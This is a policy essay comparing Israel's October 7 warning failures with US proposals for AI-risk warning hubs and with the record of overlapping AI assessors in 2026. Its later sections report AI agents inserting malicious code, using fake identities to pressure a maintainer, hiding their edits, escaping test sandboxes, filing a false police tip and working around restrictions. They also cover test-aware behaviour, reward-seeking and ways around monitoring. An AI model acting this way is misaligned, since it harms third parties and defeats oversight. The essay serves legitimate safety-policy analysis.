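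These results fit Betts's objection that leaders discount a staged argument. They also suggest why Aman's arrangement was weak. Its official dissenter had access to senior people, but anyone who disliked his argument could dismiss it because disagreeing was his job. Yet he apparently believed what he said in September 2023, so he was closer to a sincere dissenter than his title implied.

The experiments measured how people think and search for information, not whether leaders act on a warning. Their sincere dissenters also risked nothing by speaking, whereas a soldier who contradicts a lieutenant colonel risks a great deal. Hanauer and Connell argue that Aman's rigid hierarchy stifled dissent, especially from women. Sincere dissent is better than a devil's advocate's, but harder to get. A devil's advocate could combine the two by looking for people who already disagree and taking their evidence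 to leaders, instead of inventing a contrary case.

### Three readings of October 7

Advocates of duplication can answer that Israel's pluralism in 2023 was only nominal. The analysts who warned and the official devil's advocate both worked for Aman, the military intelligence directorate, and the Shin Bet largely shared Aman's assumptions. The Shin Bet also admitted that it had struggled to recruit informants in Gaza, so it had little evidence of its own to correct Aman. Roll notes that, unlike in 1973, no senior figure had spent months promoting a different view. Bar-Joseph describes conformity across most of Aman in 2023, not just in its chief. On these accounts, more Israeli agencies shared the work in 2023 than in 1973, but senior people disagreed less.

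The second reading is that people heard the dissent and rejected it. The Gaza Division's intelligence officer clearly did, and everyone who received the devil's advocate's notes may have. Leaders also had a stake in believing that Hamas wanted quiet. According to Roll, that belief came to a considerable extent from the political leadership, which had built its Palestinian strategy on it. Stein (2024) similarly argues that explanations of the surprise should include leaders' worldviews and political priorities as well as the intelligence agencies' failings.

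Rejecting a dissenting warning can be reasonable. Suppose an organization has 20 analysts, each with a 5 percent chance of warning in a quiet year and a 20 percent chance in a year when an attack is coming. At least one of them will warn in 64 percent of quiet years and in 99 percent of years with an attack. If attacks come once a century, a warning from at least one analyst should raise a leader's estimate of that year's risk from 1 percent to only about 1.5 percent. An investigator will almost always find an ignored warning after a disaster, but a leader who believed every dissenter would be on alert in most years.

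This is a much better reason to ignore a bare opinion than to ignore evidence. The noncommissioned officer could cite a written plan and drills that matched it, and her superiors could have sent more soldiers to the border for a few weeks without starting a war. That would have been the kind of small step Wirtz recommends in response to uncertain warnings.

The third reading is that no structure would have helped. Colonel Hanan Shai, whose argument Roll summarizes, thinks Israel should rely less on warning and more on being able to win after a surprise. The evidence for this reading is that Israel failed under two different arrangements, and that the agencies and the government shared the same mistaken idea. But the two arrangements were less different than the reformers intended. Stein also cites a Haaretz article about military intelligence foiling a major Hamas raid in 2014. If it could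 do that within much the same system, surprise was not inevitable, but the success also suggests that changing the structure was not the only way to avoid surprise.

The published evidence best supports a mixture of the first two readings. Israel had few independent sources of dissent, and officers near the bottom rejected the most specific warnings before the chief of staff could judge them. The case for the third is weaker, because several inexpensive steps were available and nobody took them.

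Better records could change that verdict. If the minutes show that ministers and generals read and discussed the devil's advocate's notes but did not act on them, more agencies would probably have just produced more notes for them to reject. If they never read the notes, the problem was how the notes were delivered. Drafts that Aman, the Shin Bet and the Mossad wrote before seeing one another's conclusions would show whether the agencies ever disagreed about Hamas. Investigators would also need every warning the devil's advocate unit gave over the previous decade, including the false ones, to judge how seriously a sensible leader should have taken the last four.

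An experiment could separate the effect of a warning's content from the effect of its source. Researchers could give senior officers the same evidence in a disguised case, telling some that it came from a sergeant, some from a devil's advocate and some from a rival agency. If the officers who were told it came from a rival agency acted more often, that would be good evidence for funding one. If all three groups kept to their original judgment, the money would be better spent on preparing for surprise.

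## Proposals for a lead AI-warning body

Israel started with one dominant estimator and tried to create rivals to it. In the United States, by contrast, several agencies each watch part of advanced AI, and no one is responsible for the overall judgment. The best-developed proposals would create a central point for bringing the evidence together.

These proposals followed a scare in the spring of 2026, in which the warning came from an AI company rather than a government agency. In April, as the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) recounts, Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, could find and exploit undiscovered software flaws well enough to threaten existing defenses. Anthropic at first gave the model only to a fixed group of critical infrastructure companies so that they could repair their own systems.

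### Who watches AI in the US government

The government's main AI testers work in a small center at the Commerce Department, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Until recently it was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The new name matches an executive order of September 29, 2026, which made "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*).

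Under President Biden, leading AI companies voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with the center. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes how weak the center had become by November 2026. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute. In April the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the center's parent institute has been acting director since. The center also stopped publishing reports on how safely AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress started asking why.

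The NSA judges AI models separately. In an executive order signed in June, President Trump directed the NSA, the Treasury and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, to develop a secret benchmark. According to heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*, the NSA will use it to decide which models count as frontier models, the most capable ones. Developers who take part then let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to selected partners. The order's policy statement (Federal Register, 2026) covers defending computer systems, protecting American technology from theft and developing the country's own AI capabilities.

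On October 4 Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office as members. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) adds Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

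The force began work in mid-October with 120 days to report. If the period began then, the report would be due around mid-February 2027. The force also told AI companies to report incidents. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes it as saying, "A failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated." In November the White House said that Trump had formally established the force and commissioned a report on AI risks from his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology.

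The force could become a lead body for AI warning, but the job Trump announced for it is to coordinate the federal effort to keep America ahead in AI and to protect Americans' interests. A group with that job may decide that a worrying test result matters less than staying ahead.

Clayton may also lack the time, since he now oversees all the intelligence agencies and leads the government's work on AI. *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (Gold, 2026) quotes someone who calls him "hyper-competent," but the 9/11 Commission thought the old Director of Central Intelligence had too many jobs for anyone to do well.

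### The intelligence director's office as a hub

Five months before the force existed, Rosen and Covino proposed that the White House make the director's office the "federal fusion point" for information about AI risks. They made the proposal in *After Mythos*, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank.

Under their plan, the director's office would collect classified intelligence about foreign threats. The testing center would contribute companies' reports about their own risks and outside testers' findings. The office would combine the two and send warnings to CISA and other agencies that defend networks, to the officials in charge of AI at each federal agency, and to industry. It would need separate channels for recipients with different security clearances.

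The director's office would also track rival countries' computing capacity, models, technical talent and plans for using AI. Rosen and Covino estimated that China was seven to eight months behind the American frontier. If defenders knew whether that gap was growing or shrinking, they could estimate how long they have before a rival has a model like Mythos.

Under the plan, information would flow to one place but several organizations would still produce it, so the plan centralizes less than the phrase "fusion point" suggests. Camacho and Glicksman recommend much the same arrangement for intelligence in general. The testing center would stay in the Commerce Department, and Congress would give it a permanent basis in law and at least $84 million a year, more than eight times what it gets now. The center would expand its testing to cover loss of control, in which an AI system escapes human direction,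 AI that automates AI research, and how well companies' safeguards work. Rosen and Covino also want the government to accredit private testers and share more work with the British institute.

The plan is weaker on authority, because calling an office a hub does not oblige anyone to send it information. The director does not control the Commerce Department, and the companies' cooperation is voluntary. George Tenet's 1998 memorandum had little effect even on agencies he nominally headed.

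The recipients also need enough staff to act on the hub's warnings, and better warnings are much less useful to an agency that has lost those staff. Mythos could find software flaws faster than many organizations could fix them, and the Stimson Center notes that the administration proposed cutting CISA's budget by $700 million for 2027.

### A center for agencies and companies

In *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, Rebecca Hersman (2026) puts more emphasis on what the government and the companies need to tell each other. Hersman used to run the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which works against weapons of mass destruction, and she expects the next danger to be biological. She cites a benchmark on which AI models outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists, but notes that it tested knowledge, not the ability to make a weapon.

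Companies and agencies already have ways to share information about cyberattacks because these are common, but they have none for biological attacks, which are rare. A company that wants to stop its model from helping a weapons program has to guess how such a program would use it. Intelligence officers may know, but they cannot tell people who lack a clearance, and they cannot see the suspicious requests that the company receives.

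Hersman proposes an AI Threat Fusion Center where people with security clearances from AI companies and the government would work with the same evidence. Companies would contribute suspicious patterns of use, dangerous prompts and answers, findings about what their models can do, and signs of foreign targeting, but not trade secrets or logs that identify users. The government would contribute intelligence about who is seeking dangerous capabilities and how. The center's staff would combine this information, run classified tests based on real threats, and pass on warnings in a crisis.

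The law can currently make it safer for a company to stay silent. A company that finds its model can help design a weapon may risk prosecution under rules against spreading weapons technology if it sends the details to the wrong person. Companies that pool information may also appear to be breaking antitrust law. Hersman proposes protecting companies from liability when they report in good faith, and preventing regulators and the police from using the shared data to punish them.

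Hersman models her proposed center on the National Counterterrorism Center, but gives it a narrower job than the 9/11 Commission envisaged. The Commission wanted its center to assign tasks to other agencies. Hersman's would do no spying or police work of its own, and she advises "filling gaps, not overall centralization." It would start with biology, add other subjects as needed, and leave CAISSI and the industry's existing groups in place. Officials and companies would rehearse crises together to find out where information still isn't being passed on.

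This restraint makes the center easier to build and harder to abuse, but it does not settle who would protect it from a powerful host. Hersman lets the founders choose where to house the center. The CIA absorbed the old Counterterrorist Center, which was also supposed to serve every agency. If an intelligence agency housed the new center, the center's biologists could soon be working mainly on that agency's priorities.

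### Which clues are scattered now

The 9/11 Commission's argument applies to AI only if different organizations hold pieces of evidence that mean more together, and some plainly do. Suppose a foreign weapons program is using a commercial AI model to make a virus more dangerous. The company that runs the model notices an account that keeps rewording questions the model's safeguards have blocked, but many curious students do the same. An intelligence agency knows that a small research firm is a front for the weapons program, but not that the firm uses AI. CAISSI has found that the model gives a skilled biologist real help once someone gets around its safeguards, but has no reason to think anyone has done so.

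None of the three clues would raise an alarm alone, but a person who saw all three could ask the company to check whether the account belongs to the front firm.

The two proposals would bring in different parts of the scattered evidence:

| Evidence | Who mostly holds it | Rosen and Covino's hub | Hersman's center |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign attempts to build or misuse AI | Intelligence agencies | Collects it directly | Receives it and shares it with cleared company staff |
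| Tests of models before release | CAISSI, the NSA and the companies | Gets it mainly through CAISSI | Gets companies' findings and runs its own classified tests |
| Suspicious users and prompts | Companies | Gets what companies report to CAISSI | Gets it from companies directly |
| Abilities of models that companies use only internally | Companies | Depends on new voluntary testing agreements | Depends on what companies choose to share |
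| Accidents with a company's own AI | Companies | Gets what companies report to CAISSI | Not a main subject |

Companies hold almost all of this evidence, alone or with others, whereas the agencies that failed before September 11 worked for the same government. A hub that connects only federal agencies would leave out the organizations that know the most.

Some invented probabilities show how much this matters. Let an intelligence analyst already hold one of the three clues. CAISSI's clue reaches the analyst with probability 0.6 today and 0.9 with a federal hub. The company's clue arrives with probability 0.3 while reporting is legally risky, and 0.6 if companies have protection. The analyst then gets the whole picture this often:

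| | Company reporting is risky | Companies have protection |
|---|---|---|
| No federal hub | 18% | 36% |
| Federal hub | 27% | 54% |

With these numbers, legal protection for companies helps more than the hub because it improves the step more likely to fail. Doing both helps more than doing either alone. The real probabilities are unknown, but the reasoning supports starting with Hersman's channel to the companies if the government can't do everything at once.

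A hub can share only the results of tests that someone has run. Rosen and Covino point out that companies usually use their most advanced models internally before releasing them, if they release them at all, while the center's testing agreements seem to cover only models meant for the public. If CAISSI could test only half the models that matter, every figure in the table would fall by half. The case for giving the testers more money is therefore at least as strong as the case for a hub to share their results.

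### One scale for several agencies

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (November 2026) deals with a different obstacle. In it, several agencies set a common scale for AI hazards.

A common scale helps because agencies can find the same thing and describe it differently. One agency may call a model's biological risk "high" if the model would help a trained virologist, while another may use "high" only for a model that would help a beginner. A president who hears one "high" and one "moderate" will think the agencies disagree, even if their tests gave identical results. A rule for combining the agencies' votes cannot work properly until they all vote on the same scale.

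A shared scale coordinates the agencies without merging them, because each can still run its own tests and reach its own grade. But it does not transfer evidence between them. Two agencies could agree exactly on what "high" means while each lacked a clue that the other held.

A common scale can also cause every agency to miss the same danger. Suppose the scale grades hacking and biology separately, and a model has moderate abilities in both. Someone could use the model to hack into a laboratory's computers, steal unpublished research on a virus and then get help in using that research. The combination might be far more dangerous than either grade suggests, yet every agency would report "moderate," and their agreement would look reassuring. Agencies that use a common scale should therefore also report any danger that does not fit it.

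### Political pressure on a single hub

Warnings are easier to soften if they all go through one office. ABC News reported, citing two former officials, that the government had recently asked CAISSI's leaders to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that the administration could alter or mute the center's findings to please the technology industry. This worry is about what might happen, and only anonymous sources have described the arrangement. The center had stopped publishing by August, apparently before the arrangement began, so the arrangement probably does not explain why it stopped.

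But the center's silence makes its reporting line more worrying. When it published its findings, Congress, foreign governments and rival companies could read them whatever the White House thought. Without publication, the findings may reach only the same few people who hear from the Super Intelligence Force. Suppose each official suppresses one unwelcome finding in four. If two bodies made the same finding and reported to different officials who decided independently, both reports would be suppressed about one time in 16. If they reported to the same official, both would be suppressed one time in four.

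Others told the AP's reporter that working closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. The argument is reasonable, because the center has only $10 million and no permanent director. Good evidence also does little good if it never reaches anyone with authority, as the Israeli officer who reported Hamas's drills found. OpenAI, another leading AI company, has also urged policymakers to give the center more money and support, so weakening its testers would not necessarily please the industry.

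The center could have the president's attention without giving the White House control over its conclusions. Congress could write the center's duties into law, as Rosen and Covino recommend, and require it to send each finding to the White House and to congressional committees on the same day. The White House could then promote, dispute or ignore the findings, but could not quietly change them. A president could still fire the director, which an administration has already shown it is willing to do.

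Officials can also put pressure on the companies. The Stimson Center points out that the June order followed a public clash over the military's use of Claude, Anthropic's AI, and argues that officials can use controls on risky models to discipline companies that defy them. Its essay is mainly about limits on who may use AI models, but a warning hub would face the same suspicion. The Super Intelligence Force has told companies to report incidents and threatened those that fail to take responsibility. One of its members heads the Federal Trade Commission, which can sue companies. Hersman wants to keep incident reporting separate from enforcement.

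A hub could do more harm than good if it made companies afraid to report. In the earlier example, the analyst got the whole picture 36 percent of the time when companies were protected and there was no hub. If adding a hub made those companies half as likely to report, the figure would fall to 27 percent, even though the agencies would be sharing much more with each other.

As a safeguard, Hersman suggests that companies help govern the center, which would give them more reason to trust it. But the center might then have to issue a warning about a product made by a company on its board. Companies could reasonably have a say over how the center protects their data, but not over whether it issues a warning.

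### Secret tests and one idea of danger

A hub that handles intelligence has to keep much of its work secret, and secrecy makes mistakes harder to find. The June order already raises this problem because the director of the NSA both helps set the classified standard for frontier models and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to this "concentration of authority with no outside validation." If the benchmark tested a model's ability to find single flaws but not its ability to combine several minor ones into an attack, a dangerous model might fall below the threshold, and no qualified outsider would be able to notice.

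Secrecy keeps developers from training a model to pass the tests, and attackers could learn what to try from a published list of the most worrying abilities. The Federation of American Scientists therefore proposes using outside assessors with security clearances instead of full publication. They would come from federally funded research centers such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure buildings and technical staff. These centers do not depend on AI developers for money, so they have no stake in whether a model counts as a frontier model. The review would add time, and the agencies would still make the final decision.

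The assessors would be less independent of the government than of the companies. The proposal relies on centers that already work under contract to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. These centers could catch a technical error in the benchmark, but might hesitate to say that the NSA was testing for the wrong thing. A university group or a foreign institute with its own funding would be freer to say so, though it would have more trouble getting access.

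Hersman's center would have a similar problem with staff. Security clearances take a long time to get, are limited to US citizens, and would cover few people at any company, so many of the engineers who understand a model best would never see the intelligence about it. She would give some people access for a single briefing and produce versions of reports at a lower classification level for the rest. Those versions should also explain any doubts about a source, which the reports on Iraq from the informant Curveball did not.

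Even a hub that saw all the evidence would decide what to look for according to its own idea of the danger. Hersman complains that White House guidance is too focused on hacking. The intelligence director's office has a deeper habit of looking for foreign enemies, which suits it to the weapons program case. That habit is poorly suited to loss of control, because an AI system that evades its developer's restrictions may have no foreign sponsor, no secret messages to intercept and no history that an intelligence officer would recognize. The first signs would probably be in the company's own records, and analysts at the hub might not think to ask for them unless CAISSI had enough staff and independence to tell them what was missing.

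## What overlapping AI assessors have caught and missed

No such hub exists yet. Several organizations judge the same AI models separately, much as advocates of duplication would want. Developers write reports on the risks of their own models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models for the government. METR, a nonprofit, tests models and reviews what developers write about them. Apollo Research, a safety lab, studies how models reason about their goals, and the research group Epoch AI tracks the pace of progress. If redundancy works for AI, a second assessor should sometimes find something the first one missed.

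### How much AI speeds up AI research

If each AI model helps to build the next, a dangerous one could arrive before its safeguards are ready. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this risk. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company reaches the threshold if it observes or expects its models to be improving twice as fast as their fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and if AI is a plausible cause of the speedup.

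In May, months before the question became urgent, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion on this subject. The report relied partly on a survey of how staff used the model, and METR thought the survey's sample size, broad questions and framing made it weak evidence about risk. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists a new threshold for automated research among the company's policy changes. METR's criticism may have prompted this change, though Anthropic could have had other reasons.

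The public version of the August report said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." METR also read a private version, which made this claim less confidently. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put its central estimate just below 2 and said the company had plausibly passed 2 overall. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. That is below 2, but by too little to be reassuring, and METR thought "roughly two" would have told readers more.

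METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but suggested that they might already have crossed the early-warning threshold. METR needed no new experiment for this finding, only permission to compare the public report with the private one.

METR also made its own estimate. As Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes, the equivalent of two and a half full-time people spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, held about 15 interviews and studied internal data. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. They compared progress since October 2025 with the earlier rate:

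| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other reasonable analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgment, using evidence METR could not publish | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would be no surprise |

METR thought the figure of 1.4 may be lower because Anthropic's earlier results were understated, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. The team was not unanimous about the overall judgment either.

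METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the increase. If progress had exactly doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the earlier rate. Anthropic's threshold also uses a different baseline, the fastest sustained rate before AI mattered much, whereas METR compared recent progress with the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025. If part of that period was unusually slow, METR's figure would overstate how close Anthropic was to its threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. On November 10, five days after METR published, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed in current models.

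Outsiders can't check much of this. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic explained that the details could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder in charge of its safety policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR noted that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal."

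Because of the redactions, the public has one outside opinion rather than the several that advocates of redundancy would want. A second assessor could review the same confidential evidence, record its own estimate before seeing METR's, and publish only that estimate. Readers would then learn whether the two teams agreed, and Anthropic would reveal almost nothing more.

Access to internal data mattered. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at released models could argue that Anthropic had made one jump, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. Its unreleased models make that hard to believe. Ten more assessors with only public data could all have made the same reasonable mistake.

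### Two accounts of one cyber test

In July, AISI tested how well AI agents could break into a simulated computer network. It had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how some of the agents began acting against real people. AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs, which covered seven models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

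An agent running on Mythos 5 took the most serious actions. It tried to put malicious code into a public software project, researched the project's maintainers, and created fake identities to press one of them into approving the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also used Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. That traffic set off AISI's security alert on July 28, three days after the agents began acting outside their task.

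The alert came from AISI's general security monitoring. The institute had no dedicated system for monitoring the test as it ran, and it admitted that it had been slow to reconsider whether open internet access was still safe for more capable models. Once staff understood the problem, they stopped all the runs within an hour. But the software's maintainer had refused the malicious code without knowing that it came from a government test.

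AISI was at first unsure whether the agent had identified its targets as real. It replayed the scenario to examine this question in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, published on October 23. Telling Mythos 5 that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks, even though the model often classified such an attack as harmful when asked separately. Newer Claude models attacked less, but their output also described the scenario as a test more often, so the improvement may be limited to scenarios they recognize as tests.

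Anthropic's own account, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty." The two accounts are more convincing together than either would be alone. AISI had a reason to blame the model but listed its own mistakes in setting up the test, and Anthropic had a reason to blame the test but severely criticized its own model. Both were interpreting the same handful of runs, so their agreement cannot show how often a model would do this elsewhere. AISI also planned to have METR review the incident.

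One organization's disclosure can also prompt another to check for the same problem. IT Brief New Zealand reports that Anthropic began reviewing its own cyber tests after OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped a test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic found transcripts suggesting that its own models might have reached the internet, and it halted all such tests that day. It already had these transcripts but had not known to look for them. Anthropic might not have started the review if OpenAI had only reported the incident confidentially to a regulator.

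### Checking a claim from public evidence

Some useful second opinions require no access to the model. When Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it cited a leap in the model's hacking ability. A skeptic could suspect marketing, since calling a product too dangerous to release attracts attention. Two months later, Epoch AI examined the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but could not tell how much the model improved finding them in practice.

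That distinction matters to network defenders. They urgently need to install existing patches if a model is better at exploiting known flaws, and if it also finds many new flaws, they need to prepare for attacks that no patch yet covers. Anthropic's announcement had treated the two abilities as a single reason for caution, and Epoch AI helped defenders by separating them.

Epoch AI could publish its review without Anthropic's permission, and Anthropic could not remove any of it. But Epoch had to wait for evidence to become public. Although its method suits a dispute over an announced model, it would not have revealed the faster progress inside Anthropic, which depended on models outsiders had never seen.

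### Incidents that nobody outside was watching for

Two other incidents in the summer of 2026 went badly despite all these assessors. In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The Australian government did not hear about it until September, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable."

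In July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune and The Business Times covered the case in October. The tip did no apparent damage because it was marked as spam, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable. Anthropic described a wider group of such cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), and in most of them Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. The company then suspended live internet access for all its internal tests.

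Neither case is a failure of redundancy in the strict sense, because the outside assessors were not also watching these agents. They mostly test a model before its release or review a company's report later. METR's team arrived at Anthropic in August and was studying the speed of research. The Philadelphia police had the tip but no reason to suspect that an AI had written it, and Anthropic had a record of what Claude had done but did not notice the tip. This was fragmentation, because each organization held half of the evidence and had no reason to contact the other.

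Anthropic did have people and systems whose general job was to notice problems. Its August report has sections on automated monitoring of internal use and of evaluations. The public evidence does not show why the tip went unnoticed for so long, or whether OpenAI was slow to discover the Medicare breach or slow to report it. Better monitoring would fix slow discovery, but slow reporting calls for a legal deadline.

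Adding assessors who all read the same records would help very little. Suppose an assessor reads 5 percent of a company's agent records and recognizes 80 percent of the serious problems in them. It catches 4 percent of all the serious problems. Five such assessors reading the same records can catch at most 5 percent together, but if each reads a different 5 percent, they catch 20 percent. A cruder monitor that recognizes only half of the problems but covers every record catches 50 percent.

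Outside assessors may therefore do more good by testing a company's monitoring than by reading a few records themselves. METR has done this twice in 2026. According to METR's list of its work, one employee spent three weeks looking for ways around parts of Anthropic's internal monitoring, and in October another employee did the same at OpenAI with someone from Redwood Research. Both times, they found new vulnerabilities. An inside team could have found them too, but it would have had to look for ways around its own design.

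### Who has evidence of their own

A second assessor can correct a developer only if it might reach a different answer. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, a polemic by Gyges (2026), argues that METR could not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. It takes no cash from the companies but accepts free use of their models. It has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. Gyges also traces a $10 million grant back to a funder whose main donors have invested in Anthropic.

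The argument about the grant is the weakest. Gyges admits having no proof that the money was meant for METR. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so if the grant was part of that, it was about a seventh of the total. The argument about access is much stronger, because Anthropic can stop letting METR in, which a bank cannot do to a government examiner.

METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic in May and again in November, which is some evidence of its independence. But Anthropic's chief executive had already been warning that AI was speeding up AI research, so the November finding also supported his case for a slowdown. A finding that the company badly wanted to hide would be a harder test, and the public can't know whether there has ever been one.

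Anthropic has since widened METR's access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it promised a METR team much the same access as its own employees and set standards for evaluators, including that they hold no equity in the company they assess. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR employees have equipment and workspace at Anthropic, which can still require some redactions. This access lets METR see more but also gives it more to lose if the relationship breaks down.

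The assessors also depend on one another. On its website, METR lists work with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, a partnership with AISI, and technical help for the European AI Office. An error in METR's methods could therefore appear in several assessments that look separate, a common cause of error that backups cannot remove. Anthropic's internal score and METR's main estimate of Anthropic's progress also both build on Epoch AI's index, so if benchmarks overstate how useful new models are in real research, all three organizations may overstate it.

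The evidence behind each review is a better guide to its independence than the name of the organization that wrote it:

| Review | What the assessor produced itself | What it got from others | Could it have contradicted the developer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's July cyber test | Records of the agents' actions and network traffic | Models with the filters disabled | Yes |
| Epoch AI on Mythos Preview | Analysis of published results | The published results | Yes, but only on public claims |
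| Apollo Research on OpenAI's o3 | An experiment, run jointly with OpenAI | Versions of the model from several stages of training | Yes, as long as OpenAI shared them |
| METR on the speed of research | Interviews and calculations | Scores and internal data | On what the figures meant, but hardly on whether they were accurate |
| METR on misalignment | A critique of the argument | Anthropic's own report | Only on the reasoning |

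The last of these was the least independent. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's report, and the company could veto publication, though it redacted nothing. A review like this can find a bad argument, as METR did in May, but it will rarely discover that a company has left out an inconvenient fact. Even the report under review in May relied substantially on non-public evidence, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

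AISI has the best claim to evidence of its own, because it runs its own tests and its staff report to a government rather than a developer. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes its methods for one kind of test. AISI's American counterpart might have offered a second set of government tests, but it had stopped publishing its safety results.

### When AI models do the analysis

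Assessors increasingly use AI models to help read the evidence. AISI used both automated scanning and human experts to search the transcripts of its July test. Anthropic gave METR free model access, which METR used mostly to analyze data, so it relied partly on Anthropic's AI to study Anthropic. Anthropic's August report includes a section in which Claude reviews the company's assessment of the risks from its models.

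Models from different companies can make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models. In one set of results, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong answers would agree a third of the time. The more accurate models had highly correlated errors, even across companies.

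An assessor who runs two models and investigates only where they disagree will therefore overlook many shared errors. At that rate, comparing answers would expose 40 percent of the questions that both models got wrong, compared with 67 percent if their errors were random. The questions in the study had known answers, and agent transcripts are harder to judge, so the figure for transcripts could be higher or lower. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) also found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them.

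Newer work by Apollo Research and OpenAI suggests that the way developers train models may be another shared cause. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark and colleagues (2026) took versions of o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often did what the grader wanted. If commercial models learn the same habit, an AI analyst might look for whatever conclusion it expects its grader to reward. The experiment did not test models as analysts, so this is only a plausible worry.

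Assessors can get some idea of what the models miss by having a person read a random sample of the transcripts that every model called harmless. This is slow, but it is one of the few checks that don't rely on another AI. Testers can also plant transcripts with known problems and count how many the AI analyst finds.

### Accredited verifiers

Many of these weaknesses come from letting the company decide who examines it. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark proposed instead that the government set the results it wants and license private organizations to make sure that companies achieve them. Every company would have to hire a licensed organization, and the government could revoke the licenses of organizations that did poor work. Supporters of independent verification organizations argue that private bodies could pay for scarce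 experts and change their tests faster than a government agency can.

A license would make it harder for a company to expel a critic, because the company could not operate without a verifier. But if companies can choose among verifiers, they have a reason to pick the most lenient one. Suppose four verifiers each catch 80 percent of serious faults and a fifth catches 40 percent. If the company chooses the fifth, a serious fault has a 60 percent chance of being missed. If the government assigns a verifier at random, that chance falls to 28 percent.

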